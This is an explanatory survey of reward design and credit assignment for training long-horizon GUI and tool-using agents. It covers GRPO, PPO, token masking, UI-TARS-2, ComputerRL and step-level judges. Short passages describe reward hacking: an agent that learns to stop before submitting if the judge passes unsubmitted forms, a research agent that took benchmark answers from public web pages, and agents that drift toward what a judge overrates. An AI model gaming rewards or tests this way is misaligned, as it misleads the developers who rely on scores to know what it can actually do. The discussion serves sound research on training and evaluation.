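# Reward and credit assignment for long-horizon AI agents that use tools and graphical interfaces

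## How agents learn from reward, and why long tasks are hard

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides the use of reinforcement learning on language models into three phases. Developers used it from 2022 to fit single replies to human preferences, from 2023 to improve step-by-step reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and since 2024 to train agents. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, through tools or a graphical interface, and reads the result of each action. It may search the web, run code or click through a website, and it may take tens or hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Developers must then train the model on the whole sequence of actions using a single score.

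### An exchange in thirty turns

Suppose a customer asks an agent to exchange a jacket from last month's online order for the same jacket in large, and to leave the rest of the order alone. The agent works in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling, which makes it a GUI agent. It logs in, closes a cookie banner, opens the order history, finds that the list runs to many pages, searches it for "jacket", opens the right order, looks for the exchange form, picks the new size, checks the address and confirms. With a few wrong clicks, the task takes about 30 turns.

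A turn is one output of the model, usually some reasoning and one action, together with the environment's response (here, the page that loads next). A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops or runs out of turns. The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible next output, given everything in its context so far, and the agent's output is a random draw from those probabilities. The same instruction therefore produces different rollouts, and training depends on comparing them.

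The agent never sees the whole state of the shop, a condition called partial observability. A database records whether the large is in stock, but the agent can find out only by opening the size menu. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses partial observability to distinguish agent training from the ordinary language model training that preceded it. It describes ordinary training as a single-step decision process, and agent training as a process that extends over time and stays partly hidden from the agent.

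When the rollout ends, a verifier (a program, a model or a person) checks whether the agent completed the task. For the jacket exchange, a program can return 1 if the shop's database contains exactly one exchange request, for the right item in the right size, and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward is sparse because about 29 turns pass before any score arrives. A dense reward would score many or all of the turns, for example by giving 0.1 for opening the right order. The risk is that an agent can collect such bonuses without finishing the exchange, though one family of them (potential-based shaping) provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

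A sparse reward doesn't show which of the 30 turns earned the 1 or caused the 0. Deciding how much each action contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem. The problem is older than language models, and Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, cite Marvin Minsky's 1961 work for it. They stress that only some of the actions in a rollout determine the outcome. Zhang adds that a language model's turn consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), so after finding the turn that mattered, one can still ask which of its tokens mattered.

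### The policy gradient

Most methods for training agents descend from one formula, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give in its most common form:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a_n$ in state $s_n$. For an agent, the state is in practice the whole context up to that point. The term with the $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the action more likely. The advantage, $A_n$, determines how far to move the parameters and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The sum, divided by $N$, is an average over the $N$ sampled actions. Nothing in the formula depends on why an action was good, so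 training methods differ mostly in how they compute $A_n$.

The crudest choice is to weight each action's update by the reward of the whole rollout. A success then makes all of its actions more likely, while a failure, with zero reward, changes nothing. These updates point in the right direction on average, but they vary a lot from batch to batch, and a success on a trivial task counts as much as one on a difficult task. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, the reward one would have expected anyway, which reduces the variation. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better the action or rollout did than expected. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so the same push on every action cancels out.

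The expected reward also changes during a rollout. The agent may have a one-in-four chance of completing the exchange at the login page, and perhaps a one-in-two chance once it has opened the right order. A value function predicts the final reward from the current state, and a critic is a model trained to make that prediction. Critics usually learn partly by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the one that follows it.

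Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, combines a critic with clipping, which discourages large policy changes. Rollouts take substantial time and computation to collect, so developers want several updates from each batch. But the policy-gradient formula holds only for the policy that produced the data, and repeated updates on the same data often led to destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. With the clipping setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20 percent more likely, and an action with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20 percent less likely. If an update has moved a probability the wrong way, the full correction still applies. The paper compared versions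 on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where the untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39, worse than no training, without clipping or any other restraint. Clipping is a substitute for a trust region, an explicit limit on how far one update may move the policy, and takes less computation.

### GRPO, with numbers

For a language model, the critic is typically a second model of about the same size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons to drop the critic. The second model is a burden, and it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

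GRPO replaces the critic with a group. The current policy makes $G$ rollouts of the same task, the verifier scores them $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each rollout's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ gets this same number. Training then maximizes, on average over the tasks,

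$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t m_{i,t}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and token $t$ of that rollout contributes

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for the token. The expression with "min" and "clip" is the part of PPO that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving away from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. Dividing by $L_i$ makes a token in a long rollout count for less than a token in a short one.

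Take eight rollouts of the jacket exchange, of which two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. (Zhang writes GRPO without the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.) The division matters more when results are lopsided:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
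|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard task therefore gets more than twice as much weight in training as a success on a task the agent completes half the time. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats this as one of the method's biases.

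In one of the six failures, the agent searched the order history for "jacket" at turn 6 and found the right order at once, but at turn 27 it picked medium instead of large. The verifier returned 0, so the rollout's advantage was −0.58. Every token in the rollout received that advantage, including those of the search, so the update made the search less likely even though it was the right action.

Other rollouts in the group offset some of this damage. Suppose four of the eight rollouts used the search, including both successful ones. The scores of those four rollouts add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, while the scores of the four that paged through the list by hand add up to −2.31. So one score for the whole rollout still favors useful actions on average, provided the group contains enough rollouts with and without them. The signal is noisy, however, and most of the finer methods are designed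 to reduce that noise.

When all eight rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and only the penalty term changes the model. If the agent completes the exchange 10 percent of the time, this happens in $0.9^8 = 43$ percent of groups. At 2 percent, it happens in 85 percent. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the same problem in hard reasoning tasks, where most rollouts score 0 and the group offers little guidance. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

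Two simple responses both require more rollouts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects samples with a nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only once the buffer holds a full batch. This keeps the updates meaningful but still discards the uniform groups. The other response is to use larger groups. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and at a 10 percent success rate, all 64 attempts fail in about one group in 850. But those outputs were single answers to mathematics questions, with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Sixty-four attempts at the jacket exchange would require nearly 2,000 page loads for one task.

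### Why tool outputs stay out of the loss

An agent's rollout contains a lot of text that the agent did not write. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a rollout as a prompt followed by alternating observations and actions. If training applied the formula to every token, the +1.73 from a successful exchange would also make the text of the shop's pages more likely, as if the agent had chosen it.

Training code therefore uses a mask, a list with a 1 for each token from the model and a 0 for each token from the environment. Only the tokens marked 1 count toward the probability ratio and the loss (the quantity that training minimizes). For an agent that queries databases, *ReToolSQL* (2026) emphasizes that the other tokens remain in the context because later turns have to build on what the database returned. Without the mask, such an agent would learn to reproduce the rows of the training database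 instead of learning to look things up. *Selective Rollout* adds that, without the mask, unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in the gradient.

Two experiments compared training with and without the mask. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using PPO and an outcome reward for an exact match with the right answer. The model averaged 0.431 over seven question sets with the mask and 0.343 without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with a simulated search engine, found a smaller gap with a 3-billion-parameter model, 36.07 against 34.53 on a scale of 100. The mask helped in both experiments, but the set-ups differ in too many ways to explain why the gaps differ in size. Apart from these results, the reason to mask tokens the policy did not choose is that they are not its decisions, so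 there is no credit to assign to them.

### More turns, more noise

Thirty turns is modest for an agent rollout. Zhang puts typical rollouts at 10 to 100 turns or more, and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, well over a hundred times the token limit in *DeepSeekMath*.

The difficulty of assigning credit in long tasks comes from the number of decisions rather than the amount of text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it takes to complete, and distinguishes it from the amount of text that a model can hold in its context. An agent could read one enormous document and answer in a single turn, which would require a long context but leave hardly any credit to divide because the horizon is short.

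Long tasks are hard partly for statistical reasons. The policy gradient for a rollout is a sum with one term per action. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that these terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum grows nearly linearly with the number of steps. Zhang makes a similar argument and estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than in a single-turn task. That figure fits if noise is measured as variance; if it is measured as standard deviation, the ratio is ten times worse. Either way, an equally precise update needs on the order of 100 times as many rollouts, and each rollout is longer.

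Later actions also obscure the effect of earlier ones. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that even after a correct action, the final result depends on every action still to come. Suppose the search at turn 6 was right, each of the 24 turns after it has a 95 percent chance of going right, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. The exchange then fails in 71 percent of rollouts despite the correct search. The signal, meaning the difference that one good action makes to the chance of success, can shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Jiang and colleagues write that the variance of the result can grow exponentially, but this cannot be quite right for a reward of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 0.25.

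Their other point is that GRPO uses the same baseline for every turn, the group mean, which is 0.25 in the example. That is a fair estimate of the agent's chance of success at the start, but the chance is much higher after a successful search and much lower after a failed one. The further the true value at a turn is from the baseline, the less noise subtracting the baseline removes, and in extreme cases a fixed baseline can be worse than none. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on multi-turn search, grouped the states in which the agent had received identical observations, and estimated the chance of success from each group. The gap between these estimates and the fixed baseline grew as they allowed more turns.

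The difficulty of assigning credit depends on the kinds of turns in a task as well as their number. Pernot and Retault divide turns into critical ones, where the choice of action changes the distribution of the final reward, and routine ones, where it does not. In the exchange, choosing the size is critical, while choosing whether to scroll down with the mouse wheel or the Page Down key is routine. A method that spreads one score over the rollout still makes the actions in routine turns more or less likely after every result. These changes average out to zero, so they add noise and no signal. A perfect critic would avoid this noise by giving routine turns an advantage of exactly zero every time.

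Under their assumptions, the critic's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the share of turns that are critical. The advantage would be about 3.2 times as large in a task where three turns in thirty are critical as in one where every turn is. In an artificial environment where they could set $\rho$ exactly, this law accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation over a fifty-fold range. Real critics make errors, so the law gives an upper limit on the gain from finer credit. It also implies that when most turns in a long task are critical, using a single score may lose little compared with using a critic.

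Some evidence suggests that these problems also occur outside artificial environments. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO training runs crashed on WebShop, a simulated online store, and attributes the crashes to giving different kinds of turns the same advantage and to noisy estimates of that advantage. This explanation came after the crashes, but the task is similar to the jacket exchange.

### The question and five answers

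Researchers have developed five main approaches to deciding what to reward when training an agent on long tasks, and how to divide the credit among its actions, so that it keeps improving.

- Score only the finished task, and rely on many rollouts to separate the useful actions from the useless ones.
- Judge every step, so that the search at turn 6 earns its own score whatever happens at turn 27.
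- Learn to predict success, and credit each turn with the change it makes to the prediction.
- Compare attempts at the same task, above all where two of them reach the same page and then do different things.
- Work backwards from the known answer, and credit the earlier actions that brought the agent closer to it.

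## The case for scoring only the finished task

The simplest of the five approaches gives each rollout one score, after the agent has stopped. Its supporters argue from what the user wants. The customer in the jacket exchange wants one request for the right item in the right size, and doesn't care whether the agent searched the order history or paged through it. Only the result is known to matter. A score for an intermediate turn is a guess about what helps, and if the guess is wrong, training makes the agent better at something the user didn't ask for.

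Supporters also argue that a score for the result is harder to game. An agent can collect step bonuses without finishing the exchange, but to pass a check of the shop's database, it has to do the actual task of getting the right exchange request recorded there.

Scoring only the finished task makes the training signal noisy, and the proposed remedy is to use more rollouts and more varied tasks. Averaging over four times as many rollouts halves the noise. Variety also helps separate generally useful habits from those that work only in one setting, which more attempts at one task can't do. Suppose the agent learns that the exchange button sits at a certain spot on the screen. Clicking there works every time in one shop but mostly fails across hundreds of shops, whereas checking the selected size before confirming helps in all of them.

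Even when only the result is scored, credit can be divided in different ways. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, while PPO can use a critic to give different turns different advantages from the same final score. Among GUI agents from 2025, ByteDance used PPO for UI-TARS-2, and a team from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI used a version of GRPO for ComputerRL.

### From a task to an update

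Training begins with tasks that a machine can set up and check. In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote desktop tasks by hand, each with a program that checks the result, and expanded them into a set of 8,000. ByteDance automated more of the work and covered 690 websites, according to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Models that can read images listed each website's main functions, and the pipeline dropped the functions that were too simple and turned the rest into instructions clear enough to check.

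When only the finished task is scored, the model must already succeed sometimes, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail. Lai and colleagues had several proprietary models attempt the tasks, then trained their own model to imitate only the successful rollouts, which contained more than 180,000 actions in all. For tasks that every model had failed, they picked a model at random for each action. These mixed rollouts solved tasks that no single model could.

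Agents also need computers to practice on. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run more than a thousand virtual desktops at once on an academic budget. When each desktop has its own small server, the processor is the bottleneck. Putting 64 desktops on one large server makes memory the limit instead, because they are rarely busy at the same time, and memory is much cheaper. This cut the daily cost of 128 desktops from about $300 to about $30. Each desktop also needs a 24-gigabyte disk, but the desktops share one disk image and store only their own changes, so 128 of them use 366 gigabytes instead of 3.1 terabytes. Desktop software crashes at random, so each desktop has its own manager program that detects crashes and restarts the desktop. The system retries a failed action up to ten times, and if the desktop fails for good, the task moves to another one.

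OSGym runs every task in four phases: it configures the software and files, resets the desktop to its starting state, lets the agent operate it, and evaluates the outcome. Qin and colleagues used 1,024 desktops to collect about 1,420 rollouts a minute from existing agents. The full set of roughly 2,900 rollouts cost $43 in machine rental. At that price, 64 attempts at one task would cost about a dollar, though these rollouts took only 10 to 25 steps each and longer ones would cost more.

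One jacket exchange may take 12 turns and another 60, so most of the hardware sits idle if every desktop waits for the slowest rollout. Both teams therefore collect rollouts and update the model at the same time. ByteDance starts an update as soon as enough rollouts have finished and leaves the rest in a pool for later updates. It compares this arrangement to that of Kimi-Researcher, Moonshot AI's search agent. Some of the data then comes from an older version of the policy, a problem Lai and colleagues limit by keeping few rollouts in storage.

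When a rollout ends, the verifier scores it. The training code turns the scores into advantages, updates the model, and sends the new version back to the desktops. The verifier can be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) checked 150 rollouts that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were mistaken.

### UI-TARS-2

UI-TARS-2, from September 2025, has 230 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time. Its report describes reinforcement learning in three domains, each with its own way of scoring the result.

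- In browsing tasks, the agent answers a question that takes many pages to research, working only from screenshots. To write the questions, a language model took facts from sources such as Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones and made the others vaguer. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared the agent's answer with the known one.
- In general web tasks, on the 690 websites, there was no known answer and no checking program. ByteDance gave UI-TARS-2 itself extra training as a judge. It read the text of the rollout and the last five screenshots, and scored the result.
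- In browser games, a script read values such as the score, the level and the remaining lives directly from the running game.

On 300 rollouts that people had labeled, the home-made judge reached an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100 (a measure that falls both when the judge passes failures and when it misses successes), and it passed failures fairly often. Training still worked, and ByteDance's explanation is that a failed rollout contains many correct actions, so a reward given by mistake mostly reinforces good behavior. That is plausible as long as the mistakes are scattered. If the judge regularly passed exchanges that the agent had filled in but never submitted, training would teach the agent to stop before submitting. ByteDance's researchers checked the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of such reward hacking.

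Most of the changes to PPO deal with the length of the rollouts. In early experiments, the critic's predictions were often negatively correlated with the rewards that followed, so it pushed the policy in the wrong direction. ByteDance's researchers addressed this with value pretraining. They froze the policy, collected rollouts from it, and trained the critic on the actual final results until its errors settled at a low level. They then started updating the policy. In the browsing tasks, this gave higher rewards throughout training.

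Another change concerns how far ahead each advantage looks. PPO controls this with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Near 0, an action's advantage depends on what the critic predicts a moment later, and at 1 it depends on the final result. UI-TARS-2 uses different values for training the critic and for training the policy, so that the final score reaches the critic's early predictions without fading. For the policy, the value depends on the length $l$ of the output in tokens:

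$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

That gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weight on later surprises is multiplied by $\lambda$ with every token, so an advantage covers roughly the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, which here is always 5 percent of the output. With a fixed value of 0.98, it would cover about 50 tokens however long the output was.

ByteDance also raised the upper limit of PPO's clipping, which lets the probability of a rare but successful action grow faster. It kept the lower limit tight so that training wouldn't eliminate alternatives too early. In a preliminary comparison on the two web domains, PPO earned higher and steadier rewards than GRPO.

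Training on all domains together was unstable and expensive. ByteDance instead ran reinforcement learning separately for each domain, starting from the same model each time, and then took a weighted average of the resulting parameters. The merged model did almost as well in each domain as the best specialist.

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, from 83.7 to 88.2 percent. On OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks, the rate rose from 43.0 to 47.5 percent, a gain of about 17 tasks. Across 15 games, the average score rose from 44 to 60 percent of the human level, although scores fell in three games. These comparisons probably understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the starting model had already learned from successful rollouts by earlier versions that ByteDance trained with reinforcement learning.

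Progress stalled in some games, and for those the report lists better credit assignment and a curriculum of subgoals among the likely remedies. This is a significant concession, because the team scored mainly the final result.

### ComputerRL and Entropulse

ComputerRL, from August 2025, lets the agent call functions that operate an application directly, as well as click and type. A language model writes these functions from sample tasks and tests them. Without further training, GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld rose from 11.2 to 26.2 percent with this interface. The trained agent needed at most a third as many steps as the strongest competing system. ComputerRL therefore handles long tasks partly by making them shorter, which leaves fewer actions to share the credit. Scoring only the finished task suits this interface because the same program can check a spreadsheet whether the agent edited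 it by mouse or with a function call.

Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 to every correctly formatted action in a successful rollout and 0 to every other action. They then compute advantages over all the actions in a group, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole rollouts. This changes the advantages when failed rollouts are longer than successful ones. Suppose two successful jacket exchanges take 20 turns each and six failures take 40 each. Then 40 of the 280 actions have a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.143 and the standard deviation is 0.350. Each action in a successful rollout has an advantage of +2.45 and each action in a failed one has −0.41, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under ordinary GRPO. Neither method measures how much each action contributed to the result.

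After a few hundred updates, the success rate stopped rising and the policy's entropy fell. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. When it is low, the attempts in a group look alike and there is little to compare. Lai and colleagues tried a looser clipping limit, which slowed the fall but also slowed learning. Their solution, Entropulse, alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training:

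1. During the first round of reinforcement learning, save every successful rollout.
2. Pick successful rollouts at random for each task, which mixes solutions from different stages of training.
3. Train the model to imitate them. This needs no new rollouts.
4. Start a second round of reinforcement learning.

A 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 31.9 percent after the initial imitation training to 42.0 percent after the first round of reinforcement learning. The supervised stage that followed left the rate about the same, at 41.5 percent, but raised the model's entropy, and the second round of reinforcement learning brought the rate to 45.8 percent. To check that the gain didn't come simply from more training, Lai and colleagues also continued reinforcement learning without the supervised stage, and the reward ended lower. The final agent, built on a 9-billion-parameter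 model, scored 48.9 percent on OSWorld, compared with 42.9 percent for OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time.

### What the teams added to the final score

Neither team used the final result alone. In some settings, ByteDance added rewards for correct format and penalties for length to keep the agent from stopping too soon or running indefinitely. ComputerRL withholds the reward from badly formatted actions. These additions depend on format or length, and neither requires anyone to judge whether a click brought the task closer to completion.

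Developers can also help an agent through its environment. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SKYRL-AGENT*, used only reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. When an agent had nothing but a command line, about 50 of 64 attempts failed, which made learning very slow. They gave their agent a better code search tool, whose results included suggestions for what to search for next. The agent also received hints after failed actions and warnings when it was running out of turns. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports, rose from 24.4 to 39.4 percent. Someone still had to work out which intermediate steps were useful, but the researchers put that knowledge into the text the agent read instead of the reward.

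Cao and colleagues also found a case that weakens the claim that final scores are hard to game. A research agent they were testing on difficult science questions sometimes found the benchmark's answers on public web pages. A check of the final answer gives full marks to answers found this way. They blocked those websites, which worked only because they had looked at how the agent got its answers.

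### Does practice on some tasks help with others?

A rising reward may only mean that the agent has learned its training tasks. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 32 OSWorld tasks, using eight tasks per batch and eight rollouts per task, and checked the results with OSWorld's own programs. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on the validation tasks barely moved. They concluded that the tasks were very hard for this model and that what it learned did not carry over to new tasks. They also noted that the same pattern had appeared in an earlier project, ARPO.

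With 32 tasks and eight per batch, the agent repeats each task every four updates. It can raise its reward by memorizing routes, and a memorized route earns the same final score as a general skill. Step scores on the same 32 tasks might well have the same weakness. The result is stronger evidence against training on few tasks than against final scoring, but it does show that final scoring depends on the task variety its supporters assume.

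Other runs had more tasks:

| Training by reinforcement learning | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 4,500 software bugs | SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| Same run | WebArena (websites) | 15.8 | 17.0 |
| Same run | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| UI-TARS-2, mostly browser tasks | OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| Same training | AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6 | 73.3 |
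| ComputerRL, part of a set of 8,000 desktop tasks | OSWorld (desktop) | 31.9 | 45.8 |

The number of tasks alone doesn't explain the pattern. Cao and colleagues used 4,500 tasks of a single kind, and their gains on websites and search were about the size of the sampling error of a single score on those tests. UI-TARS-2 trained on a wider mix and improved more on desktops and phones, which its web tasks did not cover. But it is also a much larger model and had far more agent training before reinforcement learning.

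Qin and colleagues wrote 244 tasks in the style of OSWorld, none overlapping with the benchmark's own, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model first by imitation and then with PPO. It scored 56.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. They did not report how much each training stage contributed, and their tasks used much the same applications as the benchmark, so the agent's skills did not have to transfer far.

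The cleanest comparison is a smaller experiment in ByteDance's report. One model practiced finding information with clicks alone. Another practiced both with clicks alone and with clicks plus direct access to tools. Both trained with the same total batch size, so the second model had about half as much practice with clicks alone, but it still did better when the researchers tested both models without the extra tools. This is one experiment, and it varied the interface rather than the tasks. None of these studies changed the number or variety of tasks while keeping everything else fixed.

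### Newer scores and longer tasks

Agents have since far exceeded both 2025 scores. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results updated on August 7, 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4 percent. UI-TARS-2 is at 53.1 percent and ComputerRL's agent is at 48.0 percent. The top entry, at 90.2 percent, is an agent framework that can also act by writing code.

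It is unclear how much final scoring contributed to this progress. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not describe how it rewarded the agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* likewise gives results without describing the training.

By late 2026 the laboratories were reporting results on OSWorld 2, a harder successor to OSWorld that awards partial credit for unfinished tasks. On the offline part of version 2.1, Anthropic reports 89.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 79.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Partial credit can hide many incomplete tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists the earlier Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent on version 2.0 with partial credit, but 41.7 percent when only fully completed tasks count. That run allowed 500 steps and used tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified.

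Without partial credit, a weaker model can lose most of its score. Qwen 3.7 Plus completes 73.3 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists its score on OSWorld 2.0 as 21.5 percent with partial credit and 2.8 percent without. If a developer trained that model on such tasks using GRPO with groups of eight and a strict final score, at least $0.972^8 \approx 80$ percent of the groups would contain no success and provide no training signal, even though the agent often completed part of the task. Demonstrations, easier tasks and better tools can all raise the success rate enough for final scoring to work. A developer who has none of these for the hardest tasks has a strong reason to reward partial progress.

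One difficulty with scoring partial progress is that someone must decide in advance what counts as progress. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, drawing on more than 67,000 human annotations, and uses language models to judge whether agents met each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent, lower than its 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Some of that difference may come from agents reaching the right result by a route the subgoals did not cover, although the two benchmarks also measure success differently.

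## The case for judging every step

A person watching the agent would see at once that choosing medium at turn 27 was a mistake and that the search at turn 6 was a good move, whatever happened later. If people can judge single actions this well, a model can learn to do it too, and training need not wait for one score for all 30 turns, based on the shop's database. Such a model is called a process reward model, and its scores are called step rewards. Step rewards distinguish the good search from the wrong size within a single failed rollout, and they can differ across eight rollouts that all failed.

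Such a judge can be used at run time or in training. At run time, the agent proposes several actions and executes the one the judge scores highest, while the agent's parameters stay the same. In training, the judge's scores become part of the reward. Success at run time is only weak evidence that the judge will work in training, because at run time it just ranks a few actions that the agent might have taken anyway. Training keeps changing the agent in response to the scores, so the agent can drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

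### Teaching a model to judge

The most direct method is to have people label each step. In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 52,000 phone interactions. Half came from agents' rollouts in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on a simulated phone, and half were single steps based on AndroidControl, a dataset with a wider range of apps. Annotators marked whether each action helped or hindered the task, and the researchers dropped the examples marked "unsure". GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label. The judge is a fine-tuned copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller predecessor of UI-TARS-2, and it writes an explanation before giving its verdict.

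Human labels were more accurate than GPT-4o's in a check of 100 examples, at 98 percent compared with 86 or 92 percent, depending on GPT-4o's prompt. A judge trained on the human labels reached 94.9 percent accuracy on new examples, compared with 89.7 percent for the best judge trained on GPT-4o's labels. Even at 94.9 percent, if the errors are independent, the judge gets all 30 turns of a jacket exchange right in only about a fifth of rollouts.

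A judge can also work from a checklist. For *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate tasks on real websites, then used GPT-4o to turn each demonstration into a short list of subgoals. The subgoals are deliberately coarse, such as "filtering" instead of one item per filter, so that they fit more than one way of completing the task. They also used other models to generate alternatives to the demonstrated actions, which gave 40,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected action.

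The trained judge first writes a checklist for the instruction. For each proposed action, it then estimates the probability that each of the $L$ items is done or in progress, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(P_l(\text{done}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\big)$$

For the jacket, the checklist items might be finding the order, opening the exchange form, choosing large, checking the address and confirming. With two items done, one in progress and two untouched, the reward is 0.5. One test requires the judge to rank the demonstrated action above four alternatives at every step of a task. The 8-billion-parameter judge did this in 85 percent of the tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and GPT-4o in at most 15 percent. The trained judge still sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, or put a filter on the checklist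 that the website didn't have.

Neither method closely examines what an action did to the screen. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trained a model to compare the screenshots before and after an action, using about 202,000 examples that needed no new human labels. The positive examples were steps from successful rollouts. Many of the negative examples paired an action with the wrong screenshot or with a screen that hadn't changed. VisCritic had an F1 score of 85.2 out of 100 for recognizing whether an action had worked, compared with 70.4 for GUI-PRA, which retrieves relevant parts of the history and checks for interface changes but reasons about them in text. However, an action can change the screen as the agent intended without advancing the task, as when the agent chooses medium from the size menu but the task requires another size.

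### Choosing among actions at run time

Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can't book eight plane tickets and keep the best one, because it may not get a refund for the other seven, so the choice has to be made before the agent acts. In their experiment, the agent proposed five actions at each step and executed the one their judge scored highest. On 165 WebArena tasks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6 to 34.6 percent and GPT-4o's from 31.5 to 39.4 percent. When an untrained GPT-4o-mini chose among GPT-4o's actions instead, the success rate fell to 26.7 percent, which was lower than with no judge.

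By choosing among three candidate actions at each step, GUI-Shepherd raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on AndroidWorld from 32.8 to 37.9 percent. Its judgments may account for only part of this gain. On AndroidControl, which tests single-action predictions, the agent chose the right type of action 77.4 percent of the time without help. This rose to 80.8 percent when the agent ranked three of its own candidates and to 81.1 percent when GUI-Shepherd ranked them, so nearly all of the improvement came from considering several actions. Chen and colleagues did not run the same comparison on complete tasks, where a separate judge might matter more.

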